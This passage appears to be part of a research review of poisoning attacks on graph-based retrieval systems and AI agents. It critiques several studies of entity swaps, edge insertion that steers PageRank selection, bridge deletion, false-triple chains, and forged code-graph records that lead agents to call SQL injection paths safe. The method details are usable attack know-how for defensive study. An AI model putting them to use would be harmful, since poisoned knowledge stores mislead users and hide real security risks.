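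| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 / 131 | 64 | 0.28 | 175 / 167 | 41 | 0.14 |

Much of the very low overlap for relations follows from the loss of nodes, because a relation can only survive if the entities at both ends do. If each node in the first graph had a 56.5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, about 32 per cent of relations would keep both ends. The actual figure was 27.7 per cent. The other three graphs show no consistent pattern of extra damage to relations either.

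The losses are very large for the number of edits. In the war article, 60 changed words would have to account for 151 lost nodes, or about 2.5 each, and for 274 lost relations. One word could remove that many if it affected an important coreference chain, but most of the 60 would have to have such an effect.

All four graphs also lost a large share of their original nodes and ended up smaller. LightRAG's graph of *The Little Prince* shrank from 163 nodes to 131. Wen and colleagues predict that broken coreference will increase the number of nodes by splitting entities. Splitting "Tarn Group" into "Tarn Group" and "Tarn" keeps the old node and adds one, so the graph should keep most of its original nodes and grow.

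A vague reference could reduce the node count if the model leaves out unclear sentences, because entities mentioned nowhere else would disappear, as Berg did in the toy example. That could explain a smaller graph, but it differs from the splitting that the paper describes and would not account for the 131 new nodes.

Another possibility is that the model chose different names and details the second time it read the text. Wen and colleagues do not explain how they matched nodes. If they compared names, an event called "Russian invasion" in one graph and "invasion of Ukraine" in the other would count as one lost node and one new one, even if the attack changed no text near it. Separating this effect from the attack's would require building two graphs from the same clean text and measuring their overlap, a comparison they do not report.

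### How much a graph changes without an attack

Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in a related task in *ATOM*. They ran the same extraction three times, using GPT-4.1 to pull facts from the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about covid-19. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero, but the facts from the second and third runs had an average overlap of only 0.21 and 0.22 with those from the first. When they split the paragraphs into single-fact statements beforehand, the overlap rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

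An overlap of 0.21 on unchanged text is no higher than the overlap Wen and colleagues found for relations in *The Little Prince* after the attack. However, this comparison exaggerates the likely noise in Wen and colleagues' graphs. Lairgi and colleagues counted two facts as the same only if the entities, the relation and the start and end dates all matched, whereas Microsoft GraphRAG treats two relations as the same if they have the same source and target. A test that compares only node names would be even easier to pass.

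*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found much less variation between extractions when the text was the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes while solving a problem. In the two cases reported, three extractions from the same piece of reasoning each yielded around 23 to 25 distinct claims, with average overlaps of 0.79 and 0.89. Here too, claims had to match exactly. Variation between runs therefore depends heavily on the text and on what the model has to extract.

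This range allows very different interpretations of Wen and colleagues' graphs. If two clean runs on the war article had a node overlap of 0.8, about 39 of the 347 nodes would disappear between runs without any attack, and the edits would account for most of the 151 losses. If the clean overlap were 0.4, the attack might have had no measurable effect on the nodes.

Several other studies report only how many items each run produced. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026) extracted 94 and 91 entities from one pharmaceutical document in two runs at a temperature of 0.2, then 83 and 86 at zero. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) describes three full runs at zero temperature on a large set of documents, in which only the order of the documents changed. The number of extracted claims varied by about 0.2 per cent, and the numbers of nodes and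 edges by less than 1 per cent.

Such steady totals suggest that a graph's size is predictable, but they don't show that its contents stay the same. In the attack on the war article, the number of nodes fell by only 6 per cent while 44 per cent of the original nodes disappeared, and the number of relations rose. Amirmoshiri and colleagues noticed that repeated runs gave entities different descriptions and linked them to different passages. They suspect that the service running the model introduces some of this randomness, since lowering the temperature did not remove it.

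Exact matching may overstate both the ordinary variation between runs and the damage from an attack. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) repeatedly extracted facts from a model's own memory. The runs produced similar amounts of output with fairly similar meaning, but only moderately similar wording. If models behave the same way when they extract facts from a document, many of the nodes and relations that seem to disappear will still be there in different words.

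Accuracy is better evidence here, because a harmless renaming of a node will not change an answer. But rebuilding a graph can also affect accuracy. In *post-graph-rag*, Rajah (2026) tested his own graph system on 20 cases from a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. When he rebuilt the graphs between runs, the same software scored 75, 70 and 60 per cent on them. When he kept the graphs fixed, the results agreed in all 80 comparisons, so nearly all the variation came from building the graphs.

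The 45-point drops in Wen and colleagues' tests are three times as large as Rajah's 15-point range and occurred on two different systems, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It could easily explain the smaller drops from replacing words with synonyms, which were 10 points on Microsoft GraphRAG and 5 on LightRAG. Rajah's range may also understate the ordinary variation in Wen and colleagues' tests. Each of his cases had its own graph, so one bad extraction could spoil only one answer. Wen and colleagues used one graph for all the questions about a document, so one missing entity could spoil several answers.

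*Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) recommends repeating the indexing several times under identical settings and reporting the spread of results. For documents this short, building five graphs each from the clean text, the version with synonyms and the poisoned version would take little computation. The average overlap between pairs of clean graphs would show how much the graphs vary without an attack, and any further drop in overlap between clean and poisoned graphs would be the effect of the edits. Asking the same questions of all fifteen graphs would allow the same comparison for accuracy.

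## Swapping entities and isolating facts

The universal word-edit attack breaks links between facts by making the wording vague. Other attacks target the links directly. A multi-hop answer depends on every relation in its chain, so an attacker can spoil it without choosing a false answer.

A chain can fail in two ways. The chain that identifies the city where Marlow Labs' owner is based normally runs from Marlow Labs to Tarn Group to Oslo. The invented archive also contains a second holding company, Fenn Group, whose head office is in Bergen. If the first link leads to Fenn Group instead of Tarn Group, the rerouted chain ends at Bergen, the wrong city. If the link between Tarn Group and Oslo disappears, the cut chain stops at Tarn Group and reaches no city.

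### One company for another

LogicPoison, an attack presented at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in 2026, reroutes chains in the graph by editing the source text. It swaps an entity for another of the same type, such as one company or city for another, so the text stays plausible. An edited sentence such as "Fenn Group bought Marlow Labs last spring" reads as well as the original.

Keeping the type also helps the attacker because Microsoft GraphRAG merges entities that share a name and a type. The Fenn Group in the edited sentence therefore joins the existing Fenn Group node, which is already linked to its head office in Bergen and its chief executive. Genuine documents then supply the rest of the false chain, which they could not do for an invented company such as Quill Holdings.

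GragPoison, Liang and colleagues' attack on graphs, also uses a second entity of the same type. It adds a competing relation and leaves the true one in place, whereas a swap removes the true relation, at least from the sentence it changes.

A thorough swap would do less harm than a partial one. Suppose the attacker exchanged the names Tarn Group and Fenn Group everywhere in the archive. Marlow Labs would then belong to Fenn Group, but Fenn Group would have its head office in Oslo, so the question about the city would still get the right answer. Only questions that name one of the two companies, or ask for one, would get wrong answers. To make the answer Bergen, the attacker has to change the sentence about the purchase but not the sentences about head offices.

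LogicPoison targets two groups of entities, those that matter to the graph as a whole and those that matter to particular questions. In the toy graph, Oslo, with a degree of 41, would belong to the first group and Tarn Group to the second. One edit to the sentence about the purchase would divert the questions about both the owner's city and its chief executive. Oslo would take more edits to attack, since its 41 relations probably come from about as many sentences and each edit moves only one company. But moving twenty of the other companies to Bergen would also cut Oslo's degree to 21, which would lower the rank of every relation it has left.

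The attacker doesn't have to plant an answer, but the edited sentence is still false and has to compete with any other document that names Tarn Group as the owner.

### Rerouting with no false fact at all

A purer test of whether connections matter would change the links and leave every fact true. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It studies graphs that several parties can add to and that serve as long-term memory for an AI agent (a language model that acts on a user's behalf). In its opening example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. An attacker adds six links to the graph, which lift a genuine but unrelated passage about a Chris Evans to the top of the results. The agent then pays the wrong author, although it never sees anything the attacker wrote.

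This works because HippoRAG 2, one of the systems they tested, uses the links to decide which passages the model sees. It ranks passages by personalised PageRank, which models a walker who starts at the entities named in the question and follows links at random, with a fixed chance α of jumping back to the start at each step. The model receives the k passages where the walker spends the most time. Fei and colleagues set α to 0.5 and k to five.

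A new edge draws some of the walker's time away from the old links. To a first approximation, a passage w outside the selection gets in if

π(w) + κ(W) > m_k, where κ(W) = (1 − α) · Σₛ π(s) · W / (W + str(s)).

Here π is the share of time the walker spent at a node before the attack, and m_k is the share for the last passage selected. The sum runs over the starting entities s to which the attacker attaches an edge of weight W, and str(s) is the total weight of the edges s already had.

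Suppose the walker starts only at Marlow Labs and spends 0.6 of its time there, and that the links from Marlow Labs have a total weight of 3. A column about office rents has a share of 0.01, and the fifth passage has 0.05. Adding an edge of weight 1 from Marlow Labs to the column adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.075, which raises the column's share to 0.085, so it is selected. If the existing links had a total weight of 39, the same edge would add only 0.0075, and the column would not be selected. Other things being equal, questions about obscure entities with few links should be the easiest to steer.

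Fei and colleagues tested the approximation by fixing their predictions for a new graph before attacking it. The predictions ranked the questions that flipped above those that did not with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. On HippoRAG 2, six edges changed the selection for up to half of the questions that the system answered through its graph.

That figure somewhat overstates the threat. A changed selection may still contain the passage with the answer, and the researchers put the edges into HippoRAG 2's graph by hand to see how the ranking would respond. HippoRAG 2 accepts only text, so an attacker would have to write text from which the extracting model produced the right edges. According to the paper, text alone can also steer the system.

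The results for Graphiti, a memory system from the company Zep, concern answers instead of selections. Graphiti can rank facts by how often people have mentioned them. When the attacker resubmitted a few of the victim's own facts, without adding anything false or deleting anything, 70 per cent of the agent's 66 previously correct answers became wrong. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can fail with all its facts intact, although the ranking rule is unusually easy to abuse.

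### Cutting the chain

BadGraph (Yan, Xu and Li, USENIX Security 2026) appears to be about isolating facts, since its full title mentions "structural knowledge isolation attacks" on GraphRAG. An isolated fact is still in the store, but the links that would lead a search to it are gone.

In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing links directly. They mainly used KG2RAG, a system that keeps each triple tied to the passage it came from. KG2RAG finds the ten passages closest to the question, collects their triples, and follows the graph from there to further passages. It then gives the model the text of the best ten.

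Their attacker deletes bridge triples, which connect the central entity of one document to the central entity of another. If one document is about Marlow Labs and another is about Tarn Group, a triple stating that one owns the other is a bridge. The attacker removes 5 per cent of the triples in the small graph that the system assembles for each question, starting with bridges and moving on to other triples if there are too few. This requires inside access, and the stored graph stays intact because the deletions happen after the question arrives.

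The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3 8B as the language model, cutting bridges lowered the score from 0.558 to 0.528. A second F1 score, for finding the passages that support the answer, fell from 0.383 to 0.370. Deleting triples at random lowered the answer score only to 0.553, so it matters which triples are deleted. But cutting bridges did only modest damage, about the same as prompt injection (0.530) and a little less than PoisonedRAG (0.516).

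A likely reason is that deleting a triple doesn't remove the passage it came from. If the search finds the document about Tarn Group's head office by its wording, the model can read the answer without any link from Marlow Labs. The model may also already know the answer, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. The loss could therefore be larger in a private archive.

Cuts did more harm when the first search was already slightly disrupted. In a second part of the attack, Tang and colleagues replaced up to five words of the question with close substitutes, chosen to push the original passages down the ranking. When the attacker could see only the ranking, these edits lowered the retrieval of supporting passages only from 0.383 to 0.379. Adding the cuts lowered it to 0.313. The same cuts lowered retrieval by 0.066 with the edits and by 0.013 without them.

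Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally repairs a poor search by leading from a half-relevant passage to the right one, and that the cuts prevent this. The results for stronger edits to the question fit that account. When the attacker used the search model's internal gradients to choose the words, the edits alone lowered the retrieval score to 0.335, and the cuts lowered it by only another 0.017, perhaps because there was less left to repair. Changing a user's question isn't poisoning, but real users often word questions badly, so a graph with missing links might do worse in use than on a benchmark with well-worded questions.

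The paper's much larger headline losses come mostly from the altered questions. The stronger edits nearly halved the answer score, from 0.558 to 0.286, while retrieval fell by only an eighth. The answer score may have fallen further partly because the model was trying to answer a garbled question. Adding the cuts lowered the score only slightly more, to 0.274. Averaged over three question sets and three search models, the cuts lowered the answer score by less than one point out of 100 with either of the two language models in the main tests.

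Losing a fact can do far more damage in a system that gives the model facts without their source passages. Graphiti marks a fact as expired when a later statement contradicts it. Fei and colleagues used this behaviour to cut chains by adding text. After one contradicting message, an agent that searched only for facts still marked valid got 64 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong. The contradicting message was not among the facts the agent read, so the errors came only from losing the true fact.

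This matters for any system that limits who can delete facts, because in Graphiti a person who may only add statements can still take a fact out of use. The 64 per cent and the three-point loss in KG2RAG aren't directly comparable, because the first attack removes the fact that a question needs and the second removes connections around it. The difference in design probably contributes too, since the text of a fact can still reach the model by another route in KG2RAG, while an agent that reads only valid facts no longer sees it.

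### A wrong answer or no answer

In the Marlow Labs example, a rerouted chain should produce the more confident error. The model's input states that Fenn Group bought Marlow Labs and that Fenn Group has its head office in Bergen, which together lead to the answer "Bergen". The chain has no missing link, and the second statement is true. Unless the input also names Tarn Group as the owner, nothing in it indicates that the answer is wrong.

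When the link to Oslo is cut, the model's input still includes the fact that Tarn Group owns Marlow Labs, but it gives no city. A cautious model would reply that the documents don't name one. The user can see this failure and look elsewhere, whereas a false answer such as "Bergen" looks the same as a correct one.

The model won't necessarily refuse, however. Local search may still return the original passage about the head office, in which case the model would answer correctly. If the company is famous, the model might answer from memory, rightly or wrongly. It might also rely on a related passage, such as one about a Tarn Group warehouse in Bergen. An agent told to pay one of two authors has a one in two chance of being right without any evidence, and the instruction to act may discourage it from stopping to ask.

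Neither Tang and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues measured how often the model gives a wrong answer and how often it declines to answer. Under F1, "Bergen" and "the documents do not say" both score zero when the right answer is "Oslo". Fei and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it was correct before the attack and both an automatic comparison and a language model judge it different from the correct answer afterwards. A refusal would also meet these criteria. The untargeted attack success rate doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals either.

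Researchers could settle this by sorting the responses they have already collected into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. If most of the 64 per cent in Graphiti were refusals, the attack would mainly make the memory less useful, but if most were wrong answers, cutting a chain would be nearly as dangerous as rerouting it.

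## False triples that complete a misleading chain

An attacker who can write directly to the graph can leave the true chain in place and add a false one. Zhao and colleagues designed such an attack for KG-RAG. Unlike GragPoison, their attack doesn't depend on a language model to extract the false relation from a document.

Their opening example is the question of which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The Manchester in the title is a town in Massachusetts. If someone adds one triple linking Manchester to England, a chain runs from the film through Manchester and England to the United Kingdom, and the system answers "the United Kingdom". The false triple is easy to believe because England has a much larger place called Manchester.

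### Building the chain

The attacker can read the graph and add to it, but knows nothing about the retriever, the language model or the correct answer. The attacker first asks GPT-4 for five plausible-sounding wrong answers, matches them loosely against the names in the graph, and asks again until five match entities there. The wrong answers should be of the right type, because if the question asks for a country, the model that writes the answer would probably ignore a person even if the search retrieved one.

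Next, the attacker needs relation paths that suit the question. A language model trained on the graph supplies them. Its training uses questions with known answers. For each question q, let W* be the set of shortest relation paths from the question's entity to the answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

(1/|W*|) · Σ log P_θ(w | q), summed over the paths w in W*,

so the model learns to propose "owned by, then based in" for a question about an owner's city.

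The attacker then takes a path w = (r₁, …, r_l) and follows every relation except the last, starting from the question's entity. For each entity e_{l−1} reached this way, the attacker adds a false triple (e_{l−1}, r_l, â), where â is one of the wrong answers. In the Marlow Labs graph, the walk leads from Marlow Labs to Tarn Group, and the attacker adds (Tarn Group, based in, Bergen). The link between the two companies is genuine, so the attacker only has to add the final triple.

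When the graph has too few matching walks, or none, the attacker picks a random entity e′ and inserts both halves of a two-step chain, such as (Marlow Labs, owned by, e′) and (e′, based in, Bergen).

The film example differs slightly from this recipe. Its false triple is in the middle of the chain, and a true triple linking England to the United Kingdom completes the chain. Under the recipe, the false triple would be the last step and would link directly to "United Kingdom".

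The attacker may only insert triples built from existing entities and relations, at most four per wrong answer, or 20 per question. Each question comes with its own piece of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, so the false ones make up less than half a per cent. Inserting more than four triples per wrong answer brought little further gain.

### Four systems under attack

Zhao and colleagues attacked RoG, GCR, G-retriever and SubgraphRAG, which differ both in how they find facts and in how they turn them into an answer. RoG uses one model, a version of Llama 2 trained on the graph, to propose paths and write the answer. In GCR, a graph-trained model proposes candidate answers with their paths, and a general model makes the final choice. G-retriever turns the retrieved subgraph into numbers that it places in front of the question, while SubgraphRAG writes the triples out as text. GPT-3.5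 wrote the final answers for GCR and SubgraphRAG.

The questions came from two public test sets built on Freebase: WebQSP, with 1,628 questions, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), with 3,531. Many questions have several correct answers, and the systems may return several, so the scores compare sets. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the system returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Exact match requires the returned set to be identical to the correct set. Hit requires only one returned answer to be correct. The table gives each score as a percentage before and after the attack.

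| System and questions | F1 | Exact match | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.34 / 38.06 | 45.76 / 8.85 | 85.87 / 75.61 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.86 / 36.45 | 47.18 / 26.71 | 64.94 / 47.95 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.07 / 63.94 | 44.29 / 34.52 | 89.80 / 85.75 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.31 / 46.93 | 36.82 / 31.44 | 62.50 / 57.46 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.94 / 50.22 | 51.29 / 27.52 | 80.28 / 75.98 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.74 / 41.82 | 41.57 / 32.91 | 56.61 / 50.86 |
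| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.39 / 46.31 | 31.88 / 25.86 | 72.36 / 67.38 |

G-retriever has no result on CWQ because processing the data would have taken over 100 hours.

RoG's F1 on WebQSP fell by 46 per cent, far more than that of SubgraphRAG (25 per cent), G-retriever (12 per cent) or GCR (10 per cent). In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues say SubgraphRAG's exact match fell by 65 per cent on WebQSP and 34 per cent on CWQ, but the scores in their table give falls of 46 and 21 per cent. The lower figures are probably right, since the text also gives 46 per cent elsewhere.

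For comparison, the researchers inserted 20 random false triples around each question's entity. On WebQSP, this lowered RoG's F1 only slightly, from 70.34 to 67.38. On CWQ, it lowered RoG's Hit score from 64.94 to 56.36, half the loss the designed attack caused. Choosing the path carefully therefore explains nearly all of the damage on WebQSP but less of it on CWQ.

### Wrong answers beside right ones

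On WebQSP, RoG lost four fifths of its exact matches but only about 10 points of its Hit score. Precision fell from 74.00 to 34.16 per cent, while recall fell from 76.06 to 63.86 per cent. RoG mostly kept giving the right answers but added wrong ones.

In one published case, the question is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. The answer key lists five languages of Chile, including Spanish. Before the attack, RoG found the chain from Bachelet through Chile to Spanish and answered "Spanish". Afterwards it retrieved that chain and six misleading ones. Five of these linked Chile to another language, and the sixth linked Bachelet to Germany by nationality and Germany to German. RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. Precision fell from 1 to 1/4 and recall stayed at 1/5, so F1 fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Both answers counted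 as hits, but neither was an exact match.

The paper's formal goal, a set of answers that does not contain the correct one, is stricter than what its highlighted scores measure. Hit comes closest to measuring this goal. RoG's Hit score fell by 17 points on CWQ, but no other drop exceeded about 10 points, and GCR and SubgraphRAG lost between 4 and 6.

This may depend more on the facts than on the models. Knowledge graphs allow many relations to have several values, so a triple giving Chile another language doesn't contradict the one for Spanish. A false birthplace would contradict the true one, because a person has only one. If this difference matters, systems should lose more hits on questions with a single correct answer. Such questions make up 51 per cent of WebQSP and 71 per cent of CWQ. All three systems tested on both sets did lose more hits on CWQ, though GCR's loss was only about one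 point larger. Splitting the existing results by the number of correct answers would be a better test.

A list of four languages, three of them wrong, is still a bad answer, and the user cannot tell which one is correct. The attack would also have affected users who read only the first item more than the Hit score suggests. RoG's first answer on WebQSP was correct 79.61 per cent of the time before the attack and 48.46 per cent afterwards. After the attack, one of the attacker's answers came first on 42.75 per cent of questions.

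That last figure probably overstates the attack's effect. The share of correct first answers fell by 31 points, so for at least 11 of the 43 points, the first answer was already wrong before the attack. Some of those wrong answers may have been the same ones the attacker later chose, since GPT-4 picked the attacker's answers for being plausible. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the systems gave the attacker's answers on the clean graph.

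### Retrieved but not always adopted

A false triple can only change an answer if the system retrieves it and the language model then uses it. Zhao and colleagues measured the two steps separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. The systems retrieved at least one triple leading to a wrong answer for over 90 per cent of the questions, but the models adopted the wrong answers less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. RoG retrieved the false answers Dutch and Portuguese for the Bachelet question and mentioned neither. But when a model adopted false answers, they usually made up a large part of its list of answers.

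The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main weakness. For RoG, the high retrieval rate is partly a result of how the test was designed. The attacker gets relation paths from the same language model that RoG uses to plan its searches, so RoG searches for the kind of path that the attacker has completed. Zhao and colleagues still call this a black-box attack because the attacker never queries or observes the deployed system. This fits the definition, but an attacker who had to guess the planner might do considerably worse.

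SubgraphRAG gives a cleaner result because it scores triples for relevance without using RoG's planner. It also retrieved most of the poisoned triples, which isn't surprising because its score doesn't depend on whether a triple is true. The false triple about Tarn Group has the right relation and sits one step from Marlow Labs, so it looks the same as the true one on relevance and distance.

GCR's result is harder to explain. It retrieves paths as RoG does but lost far less F1, and the researchers suggest that its general-purpose model filters out bad candidates at the end. Another of their experiments makes this doubtful. When they kept RoG's retrieved paths and had other models write the answers, GPT-3.5, which also makes GCR's final choice, still lost 36 per cent of its F1, against 10 per cent in GCR. Most of the difference must therefore arise earlier, when GCR selects paths and candidates.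 Its path model may rank the false chains low, or it may select paths that RoG's planner wouldn't generate.

### Changing the model that writes the answer

The same experiment compared six answering models. The table orders them by F1 on the clean graph, and RoG's row matches its results on WebQSP.

| Answering model | F1 before / after | Share of F1 lost | Exact match before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
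| Llama 2 7B | 41.00 / 22.78 | 44% | 7.49 / 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.20 / 32.02 | 41% | 26.78 / 5.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.51 / 36.19 | 36% | 31.02 / 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 / 33.00 | 43% | 41.94 / 11.81 |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 / 37.31 | 39% | 41.34 / 8.91 |
| RoG's own model | 70.34 / 38.06 | 46% | 45.76 / 8.85 |

Zhao and colleagues see a trend in which models that reason better over graphs are also more sensitive to poisoning. This is roughly true in absolute points, but a model that scores 70 can lose more points than one that scores 41. As a share of the starting score, the weakest and strongest models lost almost the same amount, and the four in between show no clear order. RoG's own model also kept the highest F1 after the attack. These figures give no reason to choose a weaker model for safety.

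The results of an older experiment are easy to misread in the same way. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) gave language models small subgraphs with nodes randomly replaced or deleted. ChatGPT's score fell further than those of two versions of Vicuna, a smaller open model, and the paper concludes that robustness falls as models grow. But it measures loss as the gap between a model's best and worst scores, which again makes the model that started higher look less robust.

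### One question at a time

Zhao and colleagues poisoned each question's piece of Freebase separately. The false triple that made Dutch an official language of Chile was present only for the question about Bachelet. In a shared graph, it would be present for every question that involves Chile's official languages. Such spread could make a poisoned graph more dangerous than a poisoned collection of documents, but this experiment can't measure it.

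A shared graph might help the attacker, because one false triple about a popular entity could work for several questions. It might also hinder the attacker, because the attack on WebQSP, with 20 triples for each of 1,628 questions, would put up to 32,560 false facts into the graph at once, and some would compete for the same place in an answer.

The results also provide little evidence about chains. About 65 per cent of the WebQSP questions and 41 per cent of the CWQ questions need only one step. For these, the false triple attaches directly to the question's entity, which makes it an ordinary false statement, much like a poisoned sentence in a document. The paper doesn't report results by number of steps, so it doesn't show whether a longer chain makes the attack any stronger.

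### Agents that query a graph

The four KG-RAG systems fetch facts before the language model starts its answer. An AI agent can instead write its own database queries and reason from the results. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that query a graph of a large body of software, with 42 million nodes representing items such as functions and packages. The agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

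The main scenario concerns SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in user input. Programmers prevent it by passing the input through a function that cleans it. The researchers added three functions to the graph, one that receives a user's request, one that cleans it and one that runs the database query, and linked them in that order. The cleaning function doesn't exist in the actual software. Before the change, when an agent was asked about this route, it replied that it couldn't confirm that the input was cleaned. Afterwards, it followed the invented chain and reported that the risk appeared to be under control.

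For the main measurements, the researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. Each model decided for itself to call a graph-query tool and then had to answer yes or no when asked whether the function was safe. One run timed out, and in the other 269 the models accepted the false claim. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 also contained caveats. If those six are not counted as acceptances, its rate is 80 per cent and the total is 263 out of 269.

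In these runs, the tool ignored the model's query and always returned the same three false functions. The test therefore measures how often the model adopts false records once it has retrieved them. The researchers repeated it with a live database and got nearly identical rates, so the shortcut doesn't seem to have distorted the result. But the size of the production graph, which the paper stresses, doesn't affect what a model does with three records it has already received.

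The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked three models for an open-ended analysis of the function's security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3.3 per cent of runs, GPT-5-mini in 6.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2 per cent. The models mostly hedged, which doesn't show that they noticed anything wrong. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider direct questions more typical.

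More convincing forgeries also succeeded more often. A function with a suspicious name fooled none of the three models tested this way, while one with a reasonable name but some odd details, such as the wrong file extension, fooled them in 15 to 32 per cent of runs. A function with correct naming and a reference to OWASP, a well-known security organisation, fooled them in 100 per cent of runs. Models usually resisted when the content itself was visibly bad. They accepted insecure code in at most 20 per cent of runs when the graph presented it as an established pattern to copy.

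The perfect score is less surprising given that no true record contradicted the false chain. The function that receives the request was also invented, and an agent that looked for it in the clean graph found nothing. In the KG-RAG attack, by contrast, the true triples stay in the graph and compete with the false ones. When the researchers gave three models a second tool for searching the source code, which showed that the cleaning function didn't exist, acceptance fell to zero for two of them and to two runs out of eight for the third. Missing records alone had not been enough to make the models reject the chain. An agent that found no trace of the function in the project's work records reasoned that not every change gets recorded there.

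Competing facts don't always help, though. In another scenario, the researchers added a fake version 99.0.1 of a real software package and asked for the latest version. The model accepted the fake version in all 270 runs. The genuine version was still in the graph, but its lower number gave the model no reason to doubt the fake one.

The paper also argues that models trust facts more when a tool supplies them. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim every time it appeared in the user's message and accepted it every time it came from the tool. But in a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the data every time in all eight versions that put it in a user message. The only lower rates, down to 40 per cent, came from plain-text tool messages. The effect of the channel seems to depend on the model and the format.

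### Deleting and relabelling triples

Zhao and colleagues leave deletion and modification to future work, and no other experiment tests these attacks against the same four systems. The available evidence comes from other settings, and much of it involves random damage rather than an attack.

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) gives useful definitions. Apart from deleting a triple, one can swap the relations of two triples, attach a triple to a different tail entity, or replace its relation. For a triple (e₁, r₁, e₂), the replacement is the relation that a scoring model s finds least plausible between the same two entities,

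r₂ = argmin_r s(e₁, r, e₂).

A real attacker would want a plausible replacement. Changing "owned by" to "supplier of" between Marlow Labs and Tarn Group would keep the two companies connected but break the path "owned by, then based in". A system that follows labels would stop at the first step, while one that gives the model nearby triples as text would include the false business relationship.

The closest test of relabelling is another scenario from Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues. They added no nodes but changed the recorded properties of an existing function so that it appeared to have passed a security review. Three models accepted the new properties in all valid runs. When the researchers showed them the old record next to the new one, only one of 89 answers changed. This is reasonable, because a real repair would leave the same trace. A record of past values therefore doesn't expose the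 tampering unless something else shows who made the change.

Replacing facts seems to do more harm than removing them. In the 2024 experiment with ChatGPT and Vicuna, replacing nodes at random hurt the answers more than deleting them at random. The researchers gave the subgraphs directly to the models, so the difference arose when the models read them, not during the search.

The location of the damage also matters. *MissDiag* (2026) removed different kinds of evidence from several types of graph question-answering system. Losing facts next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while removing what it calls source context sometimes made no difference or even helped. Zhao and colleagues attach their false triples next to the answer, so an attacker who can also delete triples could remove the true end of the chain at the same spot. RoG mostly kept the right answers on WebQSP and added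 wrong ones, so combining deletion with insertion could do much more harm there than insertion alone.

Tang and colleagues found that cutting bridges had only a modest effect on KG2RAG, which keeps the text behind each triple, and that the effect levelled off as they removed a larger share of the triples. Bridges make up only a small part of each question's graph, so the attacker may run out of bridges to cut.

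*A2RAG* (2026) confirms the value of having text to fall back on. The researchers deleted random nodes and their relations from the graph, to imitate facts lost in extraction, and left the documents alone. As deletions rose, a system that searched only the graph found far fewer of the right passages. The performance of A2RAG, which can return to the text, declined more gradually and ended up close to that of an ordinary text search. The four systems that Zhao and colleagues attacked have no text to fall back on.

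*DMI-RAG*, a poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, covers insertion, deletion and relabelling together. When 30 per cent of the graph's edges were altered, exact match on HotpotQA fell from 38.2 to 19.5 per cent for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model without special protection. The researchers always mixed the three changes in equal parts, so their results can't show which did the most harm. Most attackers also couldn't alter anywhere near 30 per cent of a large graph unnoticed.

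### False facts planted by the owner

Only a graph's owners can alter as much of it as they like. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose that companies poison their own graphs so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. Their system, AURA, attaches an encrypted mark to every node and relation to show whether it is genuine. After each search, the owner's software decrypts the marks and discards the false facts before passing the results to the language model. A thief without the key retrieves the false facts along with the genuine ones.

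AURA first looks for the smallest set of entities that includes at least one end of every triple, known in graph theory as a minimum vertex cover. In the three-triple graph about Marlow Labs, Tarn Group alone is enough, because it appears in every triple. AURA then prepares two kinds of false fact for each chosen entity. One is a false relation that a numerical graph model scores as likely, such as a base in Bergen. The other is an invented entity that copies all the genuine one's relations, such as a second company that also owns Marlow Labs, is based in Oslo and is led by I. Berg.

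To choose among these candidates, AURA compares the answers to a set of test questions with and without each one. For a candidate c and a question q, the score is

SDS(c, q) = ‖E(S(q, G)) − E(S(q, G ∪ {c}))‖,

where S gives the system's answer and E turns it into an embedding. The candidate that moves the answers furthest, on average, goes into the graph.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four question sets and four language models. Of the questions that a system had answered correctly on the clean graph, it answered 94.3 to 95.6 per cent wrongly on the poisoned one. The figure was 91.9 to 92.8 per cent for Microsoft GraphRAG when it received the triples as its input documents. With the key, every answer matched the one from the clean graph, and the whole process took at most 14 per cent longer.

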